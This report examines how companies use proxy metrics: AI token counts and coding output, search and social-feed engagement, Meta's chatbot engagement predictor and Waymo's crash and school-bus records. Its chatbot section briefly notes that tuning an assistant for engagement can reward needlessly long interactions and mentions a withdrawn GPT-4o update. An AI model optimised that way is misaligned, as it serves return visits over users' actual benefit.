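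Low counts remain as informative as before in this example. About 5% of the developers with low counts do a lot of useful work with AI, both before and after the reward. The reward gives people a reason only to raise their counts, so someone who still has a low count probably uses AI little. This result depends on my assumption that useful and less useful users pad equally often, but it is plausible that padding distorts low counts less than high ones whenever a company rewards only high numbers.

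### From tokens to software that people use

Even when employees use tokens only for real work, several steps separate that use from a useful product. Developers save their work in bundles of changes called *commits*. They then submit a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main code. The team later packages the code into a *release*, which people may or may not use.

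Token use can grow much faster than the work it supports. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The company had no token target, so padding is an unlikely explanation. Part of the increase in spending probably reflects a switch from Cursor, another coding tool, whose cost the figures omit.

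*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the later steps. It combines public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's records of AI use. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The three generations of tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

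| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (180% more) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (30% more) |

Anyone who judged these tools by lines of code would have seen a revolution, while a customer waiting for releases would have seen a modest improvement. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review and release what the AI writes. They model each stage as a combination of the material arriving from the previous stage, *X*, and human effort, *H*. In a simplified version that gives the two equal weight, output is

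*Y* = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of 0.25 for the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% unless people put in more effort. The measured losses are smaller at some steps, partly because agents now also do some of the later work, such as submitting pull requests.

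Demirer and colleagues examined new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or numbers of ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, which presumably accounts for much of the token use at Meta and Amazon.

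Estimates for the early links vary widely. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. That average includes people who used little or no AI, while Demirer and colleagues estimate the effect on people who adopted the tools, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other. A manager should still be wary of applying the 180% figure to a whole workforce.

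### The company that doubled its pull requests

He et al. provide the best evidence on what happens when a company sets a target for merged changes instead of tokens. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

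The company reached its target in the tenth month, but the size of the increase depends on the measure. The headline figure rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. It counts all pull requests that active developers submitted, merged or not, and covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31.

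AI may have caused only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months, they attributed a rise of about 46% to AI at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

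Developers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests rose little when the target was announced and more when each developer began using AI. Making a measure a target therefore does not always ruin it. A pull request is harder to fake than a token count because it has to contain a change that a person or an automated system will review.

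The evidence on quality is weaker. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as the *revert rate*, stayed flat or fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, more slowly than pull requests overall. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but He and colleagues cannot tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones.

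The flat revert rate makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it does not rule out slower damage. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found that autonomous agents consistently made code in open-source projects more complex and increased the number of warnings from automated checks. Conditions at the company in the later study were also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

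### The case for usage targets

People can't benefit directly from a tool they don't use, and they often avoid learning new ones. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's reported incentives but told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people won't change their habits without an incentive. The study of the 802 developers gives this argument some support, as it estimated a gain of about 50% three months after a developer adopted AI and about 100% after nine months. A developer who gives up after a week may therefore miss most of the benefit, though those who persisted may also have been those with the most to gain.

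Shopify, an e-commerce company, seems to have used a leaderboard successfully. It created one in 2025, when many developers were still unsure whether AI tools were worth trying. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, asked the heaviest users what they were building, which helped spread good ideas and would have made it embarrassing to pad usage. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps, which has caught runaway agents. Most of the evidence that this worked comes from Thawar. Shopify has also considered AI use in performance reviews.

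Amazon's employees described a goal that most developers should use AI at least once a week. Such a goal gives nobody a reason to consume billions of tokens, and a developer who meets it with one pointless question wastes almost nothing. A leaderboard keeps rewarding more use, because there is always somebody to overtake. A company that wants people to try a tool should therefore use a low threshold instead of a leaderboard, and drop the threshold once most people have tried the tool.

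Prolonged non-use is better evidence about whether a tool helps than heavy use is. If a developer has hardly opened a tool after six months of access, it is almost certainly not helping that developer much. This doesn't show that the tool is bad, because the developer may lack training or do work that it suits poorly. Heavy use is more ambiguous, even when nobody is inflating it, since the programmers in METR's first trial chose to use AI and were slower with it.

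### Decisions that a token count can support

A token count is an outcome measure for some decisions and at most a weak proxy for others, by the test at the start of this report. It is an outcome measure for the finance department's purposes, because the department has to pay for the tokens.

| Decision | What a token count contributes |
|---|---|
| How much computing capacity to buy | Direct evidence of demand, though current demand may include padding |
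| What budget to set | Current spending and unusual jumps, but not whether the spending is worthwhile |
| Whom to offer training | A list of people who rarely use the tool, who can then explain why |
| Which licences to withdraw | Good evidence if somebody has not used the tool for months |
| Whom to promote or dismiss | Almost nothing, and using it this way encourages padding |
| Whether AI has made the company more productive | Almost nothing without a measure of the work completed |

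Meta's plans after the leaderboard closed mostly fit the first two rows. Zhang Yaqi, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Meta's new central dashboard will help the company forecast costs, plan computing capacity and negotiate with suppliers. Amazon now reportedly tracks "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as useful AI-generated code. This measure is closer to a result than token counts are, but Amazon would still need to check whether the deployed code works and whether anyone needed it.

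Token budgets encourage workers to keep their counts low. SemiAnalysis found that some workers write early drafts with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which does not count towards their token limit, and save Claude or Codex for harder tasks. This may be sensible and cheap, but a low count is then no longer a reliable sign that someone uses little AI. If a team's count fell, its manager would have to ask whether its members had become more economical, stopped using AI or moved to a tool that the count does not cover.

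## Engagement in search, social media feeds and chatbots

Engagement can mislead a company even when nobody inflates it. In an early example, a fault in an A/B test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor results. They made over 10% more distinct queries each than users with normal results, and Bing earned over 30% more revenue from each of them. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, include the case among five puzzling results from Microsoft's tests.

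The figures mattered because Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if a short test could measure progress towards those goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

### Why worse results raised queries and revenue

People who don't find an answer in the first results often rephrase the question and search again, which adds a query. Poor results also make the advertisements look more relevant by comparison, so people click on them more and Bing earns more. Most people probably don't change search engine after a few bad searches, so a short test can end before the damage appears. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

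To find a better measure, they split Bing's monthly queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of the criterion for judging experiments at Bing. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Sessions per user should rise if satisfied people come back more often. The number of queries per session should fall when search improves, because people find their answer sooner, but it also falls when people give up. The number of users doesn't help judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people get each version.

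The number of users, sessions per user and queries per session can move in opposite directions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose Bing has 1,000 users who each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A fault then raises queries per session to 2.25, while sessions per user fall slightly to 9.9. The total rises 11% to 22,275. If 100 users later leave and the rest cut back to eight sessions a month, still with 2.25 queries per session, the total drops to 16,200, 19% below the original level.

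Sessions per user is still a usage statistic. It doesn't measure whether users find what they were looking for, which is the result that matters to them. A failed search can even raise the count, because someone who tries again an hour later adds a second session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks.

Higher revenue does not always indicate a fault. The book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) describes a new title layout that raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. An alert for suspiciously high revenue went off within hours, but the increase was real. It held up in repeated tests, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. Bing could not have distinguished this improvement from the fault by revenue alone,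 which is why it weighs revenue against measures such as sessions per user (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020, introduction).

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

People usually search because they want to find something, but they often open a social media feed without any particular task. This makes it much harder to tell whether an extra ten minutes on the feed was good for them. In spring 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including reposts, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

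Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The chronological tweets serve as a baseline because they reflect whom people chose to follow, without the ranking.

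The table gives differences between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied. If those ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones.

| What participants rated | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
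| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. But they liked the political tweets that the ranking chose less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, and anyone who looked only at time spent would have missed their lower opinion of the political tweets it chose.

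Milli and colleagues had expected people to feel happier and less angry when reading the ranked tweets, because platforms keep the versions of a ranking that bring users back. But readers felt more of all four emotions the survey measured: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Strong feelings of any kind may hold people's attention.

The researchers then simulated a feed that followed people's stated wishes. They gave each of a person's roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was happier than Twitter's and less angry, sad and anxious. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. When the researchers broke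 ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side.

This re-ranking was exploratory and used a much smaller pool of tweets than Twitter could choose from, which perhaps included polite tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. They rated a tweet's tone in the same questionnaire in which they said whether they wanted it, so disliking a tweet may have made it seem angrier to them. This is less of a concern because GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings of tone from the text alone.

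### Lasting attitudes and stated values

Feelings reported straight after reading a tweet may fade. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues, which measured people's hostility towards the other political side between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms. So a feed can make people angrier for a moment without detectably changing what they think of their opponents. But an experiment of this kind cannot show whether people who post learn, over the long term, to write whatever the ranking promotes.

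Making feeds less hostile does not necessarily reduce engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts further down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. They also cite a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. The experts' claim is encouraging, but they were describing their own industry.

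The kind of engagement also matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 about their values, such as tradition or caring for others. A language model identified the values expressed in the posts available to each person. The study then compared each person's values with those in the posts on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

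| What they compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | no difference by party | no difference by party | 0.302 |
| Posts that X's ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 | −0.150 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 | |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 | |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 | |

People followed accounts that roughly shared their values, and mostly liked and reposted posts that did too. Replies didn't follow this pattern, probably because people often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so Epstein and colleagues suspect that its ranking shows people more posts like the ones they argue with.

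The evidence for this explanation is thin. The behavioural data consist of 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and just 6.8% of engagement events were replies. The study is correlational, and in a replication the amplified posts were slightly aligned with Republicans' values (0.037) but still opposed to Democrats' (−0.199). Still, a platform could act on the finding with little effort by giving replies less weight and checking in an A/B test whether people then say they prefer their feed.

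### Predicting engagement with a chatbot

Someone may return to a chatbot because it solved a problem or because it did not. OpenAI counted daily return in favour of the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. Meta now has a system that predicts engagement before any user has tried a new version. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, explain that Meta needs such predictions because each A/B test takes seven days to read out and there are more candidate versions than tests. The system works in four steps:

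1. A candidate version of the assistant answers 4,832 fixed prompts drawn from past conversations.
2. A classifier scores each answer for how likely the user would be to start a new session within six hours. It learned this from records of real users.
3. The system averages the scores and compares them with the average for the version that serves as the control.
4. A formula combines this difference with a few other facts, including whether the candidate belongs to a higher or lower tier of model capability. Its output is the change in engagement that an A/B test should find.

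The prediction is a proxy for a measured change in engagement, which is itself a proxy for how much the assistant helps its users.

The system *abstains* from making a prediction when its interval for the change includes zero. Li and colleagues settled the formula before checking it against 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. Their main score, F1, combines the share of the system's predictions that the A/B tests confirmed with the share of clear changes in the A/B tests that the system predicted. A score of 100% would mean no false alarms and no misses.

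| Comparison | Number | Predictions made | Confirmed | No clear change in the A/B test | Opposite change | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 75 | 58 | 17 | 0 | 81.1% |
| Candidate and control in the same tier | 78 | 42 | 25 | 17 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Different tiers | 35 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 97.1% |

The full formula never predicted the wrong direction, which is impressive, but its score of 81.1% overstates how well it works. Without the other facts in the formula, the classifier scored 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times, always when comparing versions from different tiers. In those comparisons, it usually predicted that people would return more to the version they in fact used less. Adding information about the tier corrected this. Within a tier, the full formula was not clearly better than the classifier alone (66.7% against 63.0%). The 66.7% is the more relevant figure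 because Meta uses the system to choose between stages of a model's training and between sets of instructions for it, and these mostly belong to the same tier.

In an earlier set of 286 comparisons, abstaining reduced the classifier's predictions in the wrong direction from 18 to eight. But the interval accounts only for which prompts happened to be in the test, not for randomness in the assistant's answers or any error in the formula, so the system probably abstains less often than it should.

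All of these scores measure agreement with A/B tests of engagement, which Li and colleagues distinguish from welfare. They warn that tuning an assistant for engagement can reward needlessly long interactions. They say Meta should use the prediction to decide which versions to test, "never as a launch criterion or a welfare measure".

The rule is sensible but offers less protection than it seems to. A version that is never tested is unlikely to be launched, so a system that allocates tests influences what people use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could discard a version that would have helped users, especially a minority whose gains barely change the average. The A/B tests that follow also measure engagement, so only the human review that Li and colleagues recommend, or some other measure of benefit, would reveal whether the most engaging version is also the most helpful.

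### The case for trusting engagement

When people spend time on a website, they give up the chance to do something else. Economists call a preference shown through such choices a *revealed preference*, and they often trust it more than a *stated preference* from a survey. People don't give anything up by choosing one survey answer over another, so they can choose the one that makes them look good or that the researcher seems to want. For example, someone may say they want more foreign news but read only about football.

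Surveys also reach few people, so they may miss a change that affects one user in a hundred. Platforms collect far more data on behaviour than on satisfaction. Professional opinion isn't an obvious substitute. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, although the teams behind them presumably expected them to work.

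Critics of engagement metrics have the most trouble explaining why people keep returning to a service. A misleading headline can get someone to click once, but people who visit a service every week for years have had many chances to judge whether it is worth their time. If they got nothing from it, most should have left. Critics also have to explain why a considered answer on a questionnaire deserves more weight than what a person does every evening.

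### A model of impulses and considered wishes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, reply that people often choose things in the moment that they do not want on reflection. Their example is a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform, like the host, means well and only wants its users to be happy, so their argument doesn't depend on greed or advertising.

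In the model, a person looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Part of the person acts on impulse and part has considered wishes. After each item there is a probability *p* that impulse carries the person straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's *moreishness*. There is also a probability *q* that the considered part still wants more. While it does, each item is worth *v* on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. The average session length *T* and net benefit *S* are then

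*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both equations, the first term covers the items the person wanted and the second covers the extra items they looked at on impulse. The considered part of the person decides whether to open the platform, and doesn't open it if *S* would be negative. The table uses *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
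|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds people's interest for longer (*p* = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish (*p* = 0.85) | 10 | 5.7 if they visited | 0, because people stay away | 0 |

An A/B test of session length would show the same 40% increase for the second and third rows, even though one change helped people and the other removed most of the benefit they got. The last row resembles the behaviour of someone who uses a platform heavily and then abruptly deletes their account.

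A measure can also be valid at first and fail later. Suppose that more moreish content is also more enjoyable, so that *v* rises from 1.5 towards 2 as *p* rises towards 1. Benefit then grows from 5 to about 6.5 while sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11.2. If the platform keeps pushing for longer sessions, the benefit has fallen to zero by the time they reach 19.5 items. An early check would have correctly found that engagement and satisfaction rise together, but it would have given false reassurance about later changes.

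The most engaging content may not be the most beneficial, either because people consume it on impulse or because each item has less value, so they need more items to get what they came for. As an example of the second reason, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Bing's extra queries are similar.

Engagement is a good guide in the model if no content is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if *p* is never above α and *v* always stays within β of some typical value *v*₀, then choosing the most engaging content costs people at most

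2β*T* + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where *T* is the session length under the content that is best for them. With *T* = 10, *v*₀ = 1.5 and both α and β at 0.05, the loss is at most about 1.1, compared with a benefit of roughly 5. Most of that comes from the first term, since a small difference in value adds up over a long session.

The model partly supports the argument from sustained return. In the model, people come back only if they expect to gain something, so their return shows that they are no worse off than if they stayed away. But it doesn't show that they gain much, or that the latest change helped them. In the third row of the table, they still visit even though they get only a fifth of the original benefit. When a platform can change only its moreishness, the most engaging setting leaves users with a net benefit of zero.

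The strength of this argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a person's considered wishes are their real interests, as Kleinberg and colleagues treat them. Someone who thinks impulsive pleasures also count will see less harm in the third row. The second is that people can judge, on average, what a visit is worth to them. If they misjudge it, as METR's programmers misjudged the time AI saved them, they may keep returning to something that makes them worse off. The model also leaves out habits that grow with use, which would make return visits even weaker evidence of benefit.

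### Evidence that would separate habit from benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several sources of data that can show which row of the table a platform is in, which session length cannot do. None of them requires a survey of every user.

| What to look at | Sign of benefit | Sign of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after short and long sessions | Keeps rising with length | Falls once sessions get long |
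| Time people want to spend and time they do spend | Nearly equal | They spend much more than they want |
| Number of people who visit after a change that lengthens sessions | Rises | Falls |
| What people do when the platform suggests a break | Most carry on | Many leave at once |
| Voluntary break reminders as engagement grows | No more people use them | More people use them |

In the model, the second comparison also gives an estimate of moreishness. If people want to see ten items but see 14, the four extra items imply that *p* is 0.8. A platform should not aim only to minimise this gap, because the gap is also zero if nobody visits.

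The number of visitors is the most useful sign for a company that distrusts surveys, because it also measures behaviour. An A/B test fixes how many people it assigns to each version, but it can still count how many of them open the service on a given day. In the model, the considered part of the person decides whether to open the service, whereas impulse can prolong a session. This is a reason to use Bing's metric, sessions per user, outside search as well. The distinction weakens when people come across a video shared on another site, because they start watching without having decided to visit. Notifications probably have a similar effect.

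Experiments that ask people to stop using social media give more direct evidence of whether it benefits them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite two in which people who gave it up did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use reflects a large benefit. But people may also use social media for reasons other than happiness, such as following the news or keeping in touch with relatives.

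A chatbot operator could start by separating Meta's six-hour returns into those about the same problem and those about a new one. A version that increases only the first kind is probably failing more often, as the faulty Bing did. A language model could sort the returns, once someone had checked a sample of its decisions by hand, and this would come close to the count of tasks that Kohavi and colleagues wanted in 2012. Returns with new problems are a better sign, but people may also bring new problems out of habit or loneliness. A delayed survey, of the kind OpenAI could have run for ChatGPT, would help to identify those cases, as long as it included people who had not come back.

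## Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

A company that runs driverless taxis can measure the harm it wants to prevent much more easily than a chatbot operator can. A crash is a definite event, US operators must report it to the government, and researchers can compare crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In autumn 2025, however, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and nobody could have learned this from the crash figures.

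The table lists the main signals for someone deciding whether such a service is safe enough to continue.

| Signal | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and injuries per mile | Outcome measure | Serious crashes are rare, and near misses do not count |
| Complaints and observers' reports | Human judgement | Somebody has to notice the problem and report it |
| Miles and rides | Usage statistic | They show how much the cars drive, not how well |
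| Disengagements (moments when a human takes over) | Proxy | The number depends on when staff choose to take over |

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash figures on its website. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

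| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Somebody was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 180 crashes with an injury, while human drivers would have had just over 1,000. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58.

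The benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall to roughly 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

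Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can download the data and repeat it. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made a separate comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. It reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, counting only crashes likely to have been reported to the police. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage figures for the other companies.

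The human average includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. It is the right comparison for asking whether robotaxis improve on today's traffic, but beating it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they seem too small to explain a difference this large.

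### Why deaths are too rare to compare

Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. A short calculation shows why. If crashes of some kind happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of having none in *n* miles is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

*e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

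About 40,000 people die on US roads in a typical recent year, over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive 240 million miles without a death.

Waymo has passed that distance, but its website combines deaths with serious injuries. There were only about three such crashes, so between zero and three were fatal. The upper bound depends heavily on how many were fatal.

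| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even one fatal crash would put the bound above the national rate. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure counts deaths on all kinds of road, while the table counts crashes, mostly on city streets.

A more basic difficulty is that the software keeps changing. In October 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so a version in use for ten weeks would cover 20 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, 12 times the national rate. A company therefore can't rely on death statistics to find out whether its latest update is dangerous.

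### The illegal passes in Austin

Drivers throughout the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes. But the regulator judged, partly from the fleet's mileage, that there had probably been similar incidents before. This was a sensible use of a usage statistic, because a fleet that drives two million miles a week is unlikely to have failed in this way only once.

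The Atlanta case led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review footage from its bus cameras. An assistant chief of the district's police said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a problem. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the cameras had recorded 12 illegal passes by the time the district noticed in October.

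The main events were as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys software with the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 29 October | Austin ISD writes to Waymo, demanding action and unpaid fines |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software fix in all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin ISD reports 19 passes and asks Waymo to stop driving during school-run hours |
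| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opens its own inquiry |
| 9 November | NHTSA begins to examine whether the recall was adequate |

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was obstructing the bus and drove past. Waymo detected one such event through its own monitoring on 22 September, and in October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in these events.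 It is unclear whether that analysis began before or after NHTSA contacted the company.

Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes a Waymo car that drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving during school bus hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and kept driving during those hours.

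### Whether the recall fixed the problem

Waymo said in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place, and Austin ISD pointed out that five of the 19 passes came after it. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 to 14 November or earlier, when Waymo was still installing the fix. Some of the five cars may not have had it yet, so their passes are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem.

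Later passes are harder to excuse. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the district's police chief mentions one that happened on 1 December. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* adds passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

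The cars probably passed buses for more than one reason. Waymo's recall report linked only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of the first 19 passes in Austin unexplained. The pass on 12 January had a different immediate cause, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

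Engineers who tested only whether the car still made the mistake that prompted the recall could therefore have found that the fix worked. The district counted every pass, whatever its cause, so its records could show that the wider problem remained.

The matter was still open in November 2026. NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the regulator says most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported completing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In Austin's published figures, which run to January, only five of the 24 passes came after that date, so NHTSA must know of later incidents or be counting differently. The NTSB expected its inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, ending in early 2027.

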